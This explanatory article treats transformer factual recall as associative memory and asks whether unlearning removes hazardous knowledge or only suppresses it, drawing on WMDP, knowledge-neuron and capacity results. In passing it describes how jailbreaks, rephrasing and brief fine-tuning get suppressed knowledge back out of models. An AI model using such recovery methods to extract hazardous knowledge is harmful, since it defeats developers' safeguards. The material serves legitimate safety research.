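# Associative memory accounts of factual recall in transformers, and what they imply for removing knowledge

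## What a stored fact is, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns facts as it is trained to predict text. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", most such models continue with "Paris". They compute the answer from millions or billions of numbers set during training, without looking anything up. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, often describe some of those numbers as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when given a key or something close to it. On this account, the model's internal representation of "France" is the key, and the returned value makes "Paris" a more likely output.

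Developers sometimes want to remove a fact, or a whole field of facts, from a model that has already learned it. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it no longer has that knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Whether unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge or only make it harder to access depends on how the model stores facts. It also depends on what should count as removal, and researchers have used "unlearning" for several quite different results.

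### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens that can be whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that most of these models learn by next-token prediction, in which the model gives a probability to every token that could follow the tokens so far. "The capital of France is" typically makes five tokens, and the model predicts the sixth.

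A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. If a model can name the capital of France when nothing in the prompt reveals the answer, the information must be stored somewhere in the weights, but it appears in the activations only when a prompt requires it.

The computation begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe everything after that as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer turns the vector $x$ at a position into

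$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}, \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At the position of "is", a head gives a share $a_j$ to every position $j$ up to and including its own, with the shares summing to one, and then adds $\sum_j a_j\, x_j W$ to the stream at "is". The shares determine which positions the head reads from, and the weight matrix $W$ determines what information it moves. A head that puts most of its share on "France" therefore brings information about France to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

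The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues write its output as a sum over its units, or neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot a_u)\, b_u.$$

For each neuron $u$, the layer compares the stream with a vector $a_u$ and passes the strength of the match through a non-linear function $g$, which damps weak or negative matches. It then adds a second vector $b_u$ to the stream, scaled by the result.

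After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" is the most likely next token if its score is higher than every other token's, and the margin is the gap between its score and the highest of the others. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the score for "Paris" is a sum, with one direct contribution from each attention head and each MLP layer. Researchers can measure these contributions to see which parts supplied the answer.

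Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this for prompts like the France one in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Across 225 prompts, the country became noticeable at the final position at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They credit attention heads with bringing "France" forward and a deep MLP layer with turning the stream towards "Paris". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the larger GPT-2 Medium divides the work differently, with early MLP layers building up the representation at "France" and later heads taking the capital from there. So even a fact this simple may not have one obvious place to remove it.

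### The fact behind the sentence

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). The triple is separate from any sentence that expresses it, so the prompt "The capital of France is", its Spanish translation, and a quiz question that lists Paris among four cities all require the same triple. Lv and colleagues describe the same idea as a function, get_capital(X), which the model applies to the argument "France".

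The distinction matters for removal because a developer who wants to remove a fact wants to remove the triple, and training a model to produce no answer after five particular tokens achieves much less than that.

### Why developers want some knowledge gone

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces the early interest in unlearning to data-protection law, and most early methods tried to erase specific training samples or single facts. Privacy remains a concern in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), which lists names, addresses and medical records, along with copyrighted text, among the things models can reproduce from their training data.

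When the aim is to prevent misuse, the stakes are higher and the target is a whole domain of knowledge rather than a single fact. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal training) can still elicit it. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning would be safer because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks.

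The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and filter its inputs and outputs, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies or recall them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls arbitrary modification by downstream users the defining problem of open-weight safety, and notes that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) had consistently undone existing techniques for making models resist tampering. If the outer safeguards can be removed that easily, an open-weight model's safety depends on what remains in its weights.

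### What would count as removal

In the weakest sense, a fact is removed when the model no longer gives it as an answer. For example, the model no longer completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A refusal, an output filter, or a small change to the weights that pushes the score of "Paris" below that of "Lyon" can achieve this.

In a stricter sense, a fact is removed only if the model still doesn't give the answer when the question is rephrased, translated or put in another format. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite work by Lynch and colleagues on a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. Just changing the format of the questions was one of several ways to get information back. No finite test can show that a model meets this stricter standard, because a prompt nobody has tried may still produce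 the answer.

A still stricter standard requires that the activations no longer reveal the answer. A model could compute "Paris" halfway through and then suppress it before the output. Researchers can look for this because the residual stream is often readable before the last layer. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the final position from layer 23, three layers before "Austin" appears there. The model correctly outputs "Austin", so checking only the output would miss "Texas".

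Researchers can also look for the knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. Li and colleagues tried probes at every layer of models treated with CUT, the unlearning method in an early version of their paper, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They take this as evidence that CUT does more than hide the information. Deeb and Roger are not persuaded by such evidence, because probes also fail on models treated with RMU, the method in the published version, yet jailbreaks still extract the knowledge from those models. A probe examines only the activations that certain prompts produce, and a different prompt produces different activations from the same weights.

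That leaves the strictest sense, in which the weights themselves no longer carry the information. Deeb and Roger define it through a thought experiment. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If removal is complete, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from the weights in the real world, where the answer is 1948. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning process. Then the condition is

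$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells you about another. The definition is harsher than it may look. A model that always steers clear of "1948" fails it, since the avoidance gives the date away.

The older literature on unlearning has a related standard, which compares the model with one that never saw the data. Sree Shankar and colleagues state it as

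$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus D_f).$$

Here $A(D)$ is the model that results from training on the data $D$, and $D_f$ is the forget set, the data whose knowledge should be removed. The unlearned model should match a model trained on everything except the forget set. Because training involves chance, the exact version of this standard requires the same probability distribution over models, not identical weights. For a large model the standard is mostly an ideal, because retraining for every deletion costs far too much.

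The two definitions give different results when a fact is easy to infer. A model retrained without any sentence that names Paris as the capital of France might still work this out from texts about ministries and embassies. It would meet the never-trained standard by definition, though its weights would still carry information about the answer. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by limiting their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether something happened in 1948 or 1949.

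Suppression here means that the model stops giving the answer while its weights still hold information that determines it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the information, as if the model had never been trained on it. Sree Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is enough against ordinary users who might get a model to reproduce copyrighted text word for word. For hazardous knowledge, they require what they call true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one never trained on that knowledge.

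An ordinary test score can't distinguish suppression from removal, because both lead to few right answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark has this limitation, since a model might still have the knowledge but not use it. Distinguishing the two requires other measurements, such as the relearning test, which trains an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and measures whether others return.

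### WMDP and its scores

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge nevertheless consists of scores on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The version Li and colleagues published in 2024 has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public test of truly dangerous information would spread that information. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and they removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before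 and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of the dangerous information, at least when that knowledge is tested with questions.

Li and colleagues point out that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may recall individual facts but be unable to combine them. Current models score very high. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity, with the production safeguards switched off. The company still places the model below its own safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge in biology and chemistry.

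Unlearning research aims for low scores, and researchers still use them to compare new methods. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates its method by how far accuracy falls on WMDP while accuracy holds up on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The early version of the WMDP paper, which had a larger set of 4,157 questions, reports a success by this standard. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

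Turning such figures into amounts of knowledge requires an assumption about how the model guesses. If it knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, it scores $0.25 + 0.75k$. Under that assumption, Zephyr-7B went from knowing 54% of the answers to knowing about 6%.

But models do not guess at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, and that on 405 of them (about 32%), three other models picked the right option without seeing the question. Some of this comes from test-taking shortcuts, but perhaps not all. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models given only the options sometimes infer the missing question and then solve it.

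A model never trained on hazardous biology could therefore score well above 25%, and that score is the proper baseline, rather than chance. O'Brien and colleagues came close to building such a model by filtering hazardous biology text out of the training data. Even on a version of the test without the 405 guessable questions, their filtered models scored slightly higher than models trained on the material and then treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models fell to chance when the test scored each answer separately, without showing the other options.

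So a drop in score to 25% may reflect damage as well as forgetting, because the treatment may have broken the model's ability to make sensible guesses about the topic and related ones. The early WMDP results are consistent with this. CUT also sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology and computer security questions, and a treated model produced gibberish when Li and colleagues attacked it with adversarial prompts.

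## How an associative memory stores, recalls and deletes

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix of weights. Deleting a fact from it takes one subtraction, which can leave exactly the matrix that would have existed without the fact. A trained transformer is far messier, but the single-matrix case is small enough to work through by hand and shows what a clean deletion requires.

### Storing facts by adding them up

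Each fact needs two vectors, a key $k_i$ (for the capital of France, say) and a value $v_i$ that points towards "Paris". (Attention heads have "keys" and "values" of their own, which are different vectors.) The outer product $v_i k_i^\top$ is a matrix formed by multiplying every number in $v_i$ by every number in $k_i$. To store $N$ facts, add up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top.$$

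To look up fact $j$, multiply the matrix by its key. The result splits into two parts:

$$W k_j = \underbrace{(k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i}_{\text{crosstalk}}.$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ measures how much two keys overlap. For keys of length one, it is 1 when the keys are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, there is no crosstalk and the memory returns $v_j$ exactly. But a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys, so a memory that holds more facts must use superposition, in which keys overlap and every lookup has some crosstalk.

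Storing a fact generally changes every weight, so no weight belongs to a single fact. But each fact is a separate term in the sum, so subtracting that term can remove the fact.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote down this sum and called the unwanted part of a lookup crosstalk. The design tolerates damage. By Kohonen's formulas, a memory that holds one pattern, stored under a key of 1,000 components that are each $+1$ or $-1$, can keep only a random tenth of its weights and still return the pattern with an error of about 10%. The memory also tolerates an incomplete key. In a simulation with 140 input elements, Kohonen superposed two patterns in 4,000 randomly wired connections, and part of either pattern was enough to bring back most of the rest. This tolerance makes it harder to delete a fact, because damaging some of the weights or blocking part of the key may leave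 the fact retrievable.

In the same year, *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) reached the same sum from neuroscience. One group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. This rule uses only local information, yet together the connections store the sum of outer products. Anderson called the memory "interactive" because the stored traces interact, so recall returns the associated pattern plus a calculable amount of noise from the other traces.

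Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network whose state settles into a stored pattern, so that a large enough part of a memory recovers the whole. Recall becomes unreliable once the number of patterns exceeds about 0.14 times the number of neurons. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026) points out that even below this limit, the network has many stable states that match no single stored pattern. (Physicists who study these networks use "unlearning" for a procedure that weakens such spurious states, not for removing a fact.) In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield raised the limit by making close matches count for much more than distant ones, an idea discussed below in terms of kernels.

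### Three facts in two dimensions

Suppose a memory stores three capitals using two-dimensional keys: $(1, 0)$ for France, $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Poland and $(0, 1)$ for Japan. Each key has length one, but three keys in two dimensions can't all be at right angles to one another. The values for "Paris", "Warsaw" and "Tokyo" also have length one, and they are at right angles to one another, which requires three output dimensions. An answer's score is the dot product of its value with the memory's output. In this example, the score equals the dot product of the key stored with that answer and the query key.

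The table gives the scores in the order Paris, Warsaw, Tokyo, for the full memory and for two attempts to delete Warsaw.

| Key in the query | All three facts stored | Warsaw's outer product subtracted | Only 0.3 of it subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.42, 0 |
| Poland | 0.6, 1, 0.8 | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Japan | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.56, 1 |

With all three facts stored, the right answer has the highest score at every key, so the memory recalls three facts using two-dimensional keys. The margins are 0.4 for France and 0.2 for Poland and Japan.

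Subtracting Warsaw's entire outer product leaves $v_1 k_1^\top + v_3 k_3^\top$, the matrix that the other two facts alone would have produced, so the deletion meets the never-trained standard exactly. The two remaining facts also become easier to recall, and both margins rise to 1, because Warsaw no longer contributes crosstalk. The key for Poland now retrieves "Tokyo" because the key for Japan is the closest one left, so a wrong answer after deletion doesn't mean that the deletion failed.

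In the last column, Warsaw's score at its own key falls to 0.7, just below Tokyo's 0.8. The top answers are now Paris, Tokyo and Tokyo, the same as after the full subtraction. A test that checks only the top answer would count Warsaw as deleted in both cases, but 70% of the association remains after the partial subtraction. This is a minimal example of suppression, and any partial subtraction of more than 20% produces it.

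The two memories do differ in how much of the outer product must be added back before they return Warsaw again. A little more than a tenth is enough after the partial subtraction, but it takes more than eight tenths after the full one. Researchers use relearning tests to look for this kind of difference in real models.

### Deleting from a finished sum

The exact subtraction used three pieces of information: Warsaw's key, its value and the strength with which the memory had stored it. A developer with a finished matrix may know only the key. Looking it up returns $0.6\,v_1 + v_2 + 0.8\,v_3$, a blend of all three answers. The obvious next step is to subtract whatever came back, so that the memory returns nothing for Poland:

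$$W' = W - (W k_2)\, k_2^\top.$$

This removes Warsaw but also weakens the other two facts. The score of "Paris" at France's key falls from 1 to 0.64, and that of "Tokyo" at Japan's key to 0.36. In general, a fact whose key overlaps with the deleted key by $c$ keeps $1 - c^2$ of its signal.

The damage to other associations grows with the number of deletions. A linear memory that returns nothing at $d$ independent keys returns nothing at any key. In the example, making the memory return nothing for both Poland and Japan would also make it return nothing for France, whereas subtracting their two outer products would leave France's association intact. So a developer who can isolate individual associations can delete them with much less damage than one who can only blank out keys. Model-editing methods, which also make changes in the form of a single outer product, face the same problem of overlapping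 keys.

### How many facts fit

Facts overlap more as more of them share the matrix, and two results on how many it can hold seem at first to contradict each other. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, assume random keys and values and compare the squared length of the crosstalk with that of the signal. The ratio is about $N/d$, where $N$ is the number of facts and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. Once there are more facts than dimensions, most of what the memory returns is noise, so on this measure it holds about $d$ facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that the same sum of outer products can hold about $d^2$ facts, or roughly one per weight, up to logarithmic factors.

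Both results are right because they are based on different standards for recall. Zhong and colleagues require the returned vector to be close to the stored value, while Nichani and colleagues require only that the right answer score highest, as when a language model picks its most likely next token.

To see why the second standard is so much easier, take keys and values that are random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions. Two such keys have an overlap whose square averages $1/d$, so the crosstalk from $N$ facts has a squared length of about $N/d$. But the crosstalk points in no particular direction. A single answer's score picks up only the part that lies along that answer's own vector, which is on average $1/d$ of the squared length. The noise in one score therefore has a variance of about

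$$\frac{N}{d} \cdot \frac{1}{d} = \frac{N}{d^2}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the crosstalk vector is about three times as long as the signal, so the returned vector looks little like the stored value. But the noise in any one score is typically only 0.1, against a signal of 1, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 wrong answers reaches only about 0.43. Nichani and colleagues calculate that the right answer's lead over any one wrong answer has a mean of 1 and a variance of about $2/d + 2N/d^2$.

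They also prove that to correctly answer $N$ questions, where each answer was drawn at random from $M$ possibilities, a model must hold at least $N \log M$ bits of information about the answers. With 10,000 possible answers, that is about 13 bits per fact. Removing a fact means getting rid of those bits, while suppressing it can leave them in the model.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large random memories. A matrix can rank every right answer first if $d^2$ is greater than $2N \log N$ (natural logarithm), and no matrix can below that. The logarithm appears because each right answer must score higher than the largest of $N-1$ noisy scores, which grows slowly with $N$. For the plain sum of outer products, they prove that $d^2$ greater than $8N \log N$ is enough and say that no smaller constant would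 do. For $d = 1{,}000$, the limits are about 13,000 facts for the plain sum and about 46,500 for the best possible matrix. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same $2N \log N$ limit by a different route. The networks they trained held somewhat more than the formula predicts, because capacity approaches the predicted value slowly as size increases.

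A memory past its limit loses its facts gradually. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a looser standard, in which the right answer need only be near the top of the ranking. Their formula for keeping nearly every right answer in the top tenth allows about $0.25\,d^2$ facts, or about 250,000 for $d = 1{,}000$. At that load the memory cannot rank every right answer first, but its scores still contain much information about which answers are right. The same could be true of an unlearned model that has stopped ranking the right answer first.

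### What the best memories do differently

The best matrices hold more facts than the plain sum because they spread the scores differently. In the plain sum, the scores of right answers vary widely, so some facts have far more margin than they need while others fail. Giorlandino and colleagues found that memories trained close to capacity raise the score of each right answer to just above the highest score a wrong answer is likely to reach. The scores of wrong answers keep the same bell-shaped spread as in the plain sum. This pattern appeared both in their theory and in networks they trained with 150-dimensional vectors.

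When the right answer scores only slightly higher than its competitors, a small change to the weights can move it out of first place, which suppresses the fact. Removing the association still takes as large a subtraction as it would if the margin were wide. This is an inference from a linear model with random keys, so it doesn't provide numbers for real transformers. But it gives a reason to expect that a small intervention on a densely packed memory will suppress facts more often than it removes them.

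Efficient storage also prevents exact deletion by subtraction. Barnfield and colleagues reach the best capacity by starting with the plain sum, finding the facts whose margins are too small, and strengthening each one according to its shortfall, which depends on crosstalk from all the other facts. If someone later subtracts one fact, the strengths of other facts still include the adjustments that its crosstalk made necessary. This trace may be faint, but the deletion is incomplete under the strictest definition of removal, which requires that the weights carry no information about the answer.

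Ordinary training has a similar effect. Nichani and colleagues note that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss yields the plain sum. Training a language model takes many steps, and each adjusts the weights based on the model's current errors, which depend on everything it has learned so far. The final weights are still a sum of updates, but each fact's contribution now depends on the other facts.

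### Kernels and sharper recall

So far each stored value has counted in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the query. A memory can instead pass the overlap through a non-linear function, called a kernel and written $\kappa$, before it adds up the values:

$$\text{recall}(q) = \sum_i v_i\, \kappa(k_i, q).$$

A steep kernel reduces small overlaps much more than large ones, which cuts crosstalk. Cubing the overlaps in the three-capital example changes the scores at Poland's key from 0.6, 1 and 0.8 to about 0.22, 1 and 0.51, so the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.49. Nichani and colleagues use powers of the overlap in this way to prove that an MLP layer can also store nearly as many facts as it has weights. They liken the construction to Krotov and Hopfield's memory.

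Zhong and colleagues compare three kernels by how much noise accompanies the signal. For random keys, the ratio of noise to signal is about $N/d$ with no kernel. It is $N/2d$ with ReLU, a common choice in MLP layers that sets negative matches to zero. With the exponential kernel of softmax attention, at its usual scaling, the ratio is about

$$\frac{N}{e^{\,2(\sqrt{d}-1)}}.$$

For 1,000 facts and 64-dimensional keys, this is about 16 with no kernel, 8 with ReLU and less than 0.001 with the exponential. The exponential kernel can therefore return the stored vector almost without noise. By the limit given above, no linear memory could even rank every right answer first in this case.

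*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) analyses a memory that Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988, which has many storage locations with fixed random addresses. The memory stores a value by adding it to every location within a set distance of its key, and recalls a value by combining all the locations near the query. The number of locations two keys share falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so recall weights nearby keys steeply even though the design contains no explicit exponential. Each location holds the sum of many values, so emptying one location takes a little from many facts and may remove none of them. If we know which locations received a value, we can easily remove that fact exactly by subtracting the value from each of them.

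Kernels affect deletion in two ways. They widen margins, so a fact takes more subtraction to suppress. With cubed overlaps, subtracting 30% of Warsaw leaves its score at 0.7, still above Tokyo's 0.51. Steeper kernels also require a developer to know the key more exactly. If the developer subtracts Warsaw at $(0.8, 0.6)$, slightly off Poland's true key, Warsaw's score at the true key falls to 0.04 in the linear memory but only to about 0.12 in the cubic one.

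### A working store with a subtract operation

In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) tested deletion by subtraction in Kathleen, a small language model that processes text byte by byte and has no attention. Its memory, which Fountzoulas calls a notebook, is a vector of 2,048 numbers. As the model reads, it writes associations between the last few bytes and the next byte into the notebook. The notebook uses a compressed relative of the outer product, but its contents are still a sum, so the same arithmetic applies.

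Each text in the test contained five made-up facts among filler, and the model had to recall one of them. To erase a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed what the passage containing it had written to the notebook and subtracted that. On texts of 512 bytes, recall was 82.5% before the subtraction. Afterwards it was 4.3% for the erased fact, where guessing would give 3.8%, and 84.1% for the other four. On texts four times as long, recall after the subtraction was 3.1% for the erased fact and 84.5% for the others. The three-capital example predicts the slight improvement in the remaining facts, since erasing a fact also removes its crosstalk.

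Low accuracy alone would not prove removal, as the partial subtraction showed. Fountzoulas also read the notebook without the rest of the model, and recall of the erased fact was again at chance, 3.5% on the shorter texts. The procedure is better evidence, because it subtracts what was written to store the fact instead of training the model until it stops answering.

The experiment provides a case where deletion works and the reasons are easy to inspect, but the result does not carry over to facts in trained weights. The notebook holds facts from the text in front of the model and is reset for each new text. The models had at most 3.4 million parameters. Fountzoulas, who has filed a provisional patent application on the mechanism, says that weights trained by gradient descent do not allow this kind of deletion without retraining.

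### Four conditions for clean deletion

Subtraction removes a fact cleanly when four conditions hold. Kathleen's notebook satisfies all four, at least approximately, because of how it was built. Only experiments can show whether a transformer satisfies each of them.

1. **The association sits in a known place.** Kathleen's facts are all in one vector. If two matrices each hold half of an association and a developer clears one, the other half remains, and half may be enough to bring the answer back. Transformers give some cause for concern here, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium already divide the recall of capitals differently between their layers.

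2. **Every key that reaches it is known.** Fountzoulas could recompute the keys from the text. A trained model may store the same answer under several keys, perhaps for different names or phrasings. Suppose the three-capital memory had also stored Warsaw under a second key, $(0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting only the original association would leave Warsaw with a score of 0.96 at Poland's usual key, still ahead of Tokyo's 0.8, and the deletion would not change the answer at all.

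3. **That key overlaps little with the keys to be kept.** This matters most when a developer knows the key but can't isolate the association. Random keys in 1,000 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 0.03, and blanking out one costs another only about 0.1% of its signal. Keys in a trained model are not random, and related subjects may well have similar ones. The overlap would then be worst between hazardous knowledge and the legitimate science next to it. The damage that CUT did to ordinary virology questions would fit this explanation, though it could have other causes.

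4. **Nothing else in the network can regenerate the answer.** Without its notebook, Kathleen scored about 4% on a version of the same task, so it had no other way to produce the facts. A large language model might work out a deleted capital from what it knows about ministries and embassies, or combine several harmless facts into the one that a developer took out. Each of those facts has its own key and its own place in the weights, and subtracting the capital leaves them all intact.

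## MLP layers as stores of facts

The MLP contains about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer, so it is an obvious place to look for stored facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that MLP layers work as associative memories. The proposal has held up fairly well, though probably not in its most natural version, in which each neuron stores its own fact. A fact is more likely to be stored as a pattern across many neurons, which changes what a developer would have to do to delete it.

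### What a neuron matches and what it adds

For an input $x$, an MLP layer computes $\sum_u g(x \cdot a_u)\, b_u$, which has the same form as a kernel memory. Each neuron's input vector $a_u$ acts as a key, its output vector $b_u$ as the value, and the activation function $g$ as the kernel.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Suppose one neuron's input vector points along both the "Michael" direction and the "Jordan" direction. The match is 2 if both names are present and 1 if only one is, as with Michael Jackson or the river Jordan. If the neuron ignores any match below 1.5, it responds only to the full name. Its output vector then adds a "basketball" direction to the stream, and another attention head carries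 this to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues use "key" for a neuron's vector of input weights, while *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for the neurons' activations. Below, a fact's key is the vector that arrives at the layer when the model has to recall the fact. It coincides with a neuron's input weights only if each neuron stores one association.

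Geva and colleagues studied what neurons respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and searched the training text for the 25 sentence openings that best matched each neuron's input vector. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text that ended in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the higher layers, and a neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

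Geva and colleagues also compared each output vector with the vocabulary to find its top-scoring token, then checked whether that token came next in the neuron's best-matching example. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still so low that few neurons can be read as a simple rule for the next word.

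These patterns are not facts in the sense of subject, relation and answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top-ranked token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while other patterns require a combination of neurons.

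### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, and a set of 27,738 facts with several phrasings of each. The version of BERT they chose has 36,864 MLP neurons. For each neuron they raised the activation gradually from zero to its normal level $\bar{w}_u$ and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

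$$\text{Attr}(u) = \bar{w}_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Pr(\text{answer} \mid w_u = \alpha \bar{w}_u)}{\partial w_u}\, d\alpha.$$

A high score on one prompt might reflect the prompt's grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored high on most phrasings of the same fact. They called these knowledge neurons and found an average of 4.13 per fact. This average is weak evidence of how many neurons store a fact, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

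The knowledge neurons affect the model's answers. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation reduced the probability by only 1.5%. Sentences from the web that linked the subject with the answer activated the knowledge neurons much more than other sentences about the subject did.

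Dai and colleagues then tried to erase whole relations. For each of four kinds of personal information, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that the model typically gives the right word, so the typical probability of the correct birthplace fell from about 1 in 1,450 to about 1 in 3,000. The effect was selective, but it only halved the probability, which is far from removing the facts.

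Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same kind of search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron that favors the singular words "this" and "that", and another that favors the plural words "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can go with a singular noun and only occurs more often with plural ones. They conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which reflect how words occur together and do not amount to knowledge.

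The grammar result shows that the search finds neurons which push the output towards certain words, whether the reason is grammar or a fact. It doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since an MLP could store both in the same way. It also matters little to someone deleting a fact whether what they delete counts as "knowledge".

The neurons' weak effect matters more. Silencing the grammar neurons changed which word the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Silencing four neurons in BERT left the right answer with about 71% of its probability on average. If those neurons had held the whole fact, the model should have been left guessing, so most of what produced the answer must have been elsewhere.

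### Why one neuron per fact would waste space

Storing one fact per neuron would be extremely inefficient, which is also a reason to expect facts to be spread across neurons. In the Wikipedia model, each neuron has an input vector and an output vector with 1,024 weights each. At 16 bits per weight, that is more than 32,000 bits per neuron, while a fact with 10,000 possible answers takes only about 13. With one fact per neuron, the model could hold only 65,536 facts.

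The MLP construction by Nichani and colleagues, which can hold nearly as many facts as it has weights, avoids this waste by making every neuron contribute to every fact. It starts with random input vectors and then sets each neuron's output vector to a blend of all the answers:

$$b_u = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, h(a_u \cdot k_i).$$

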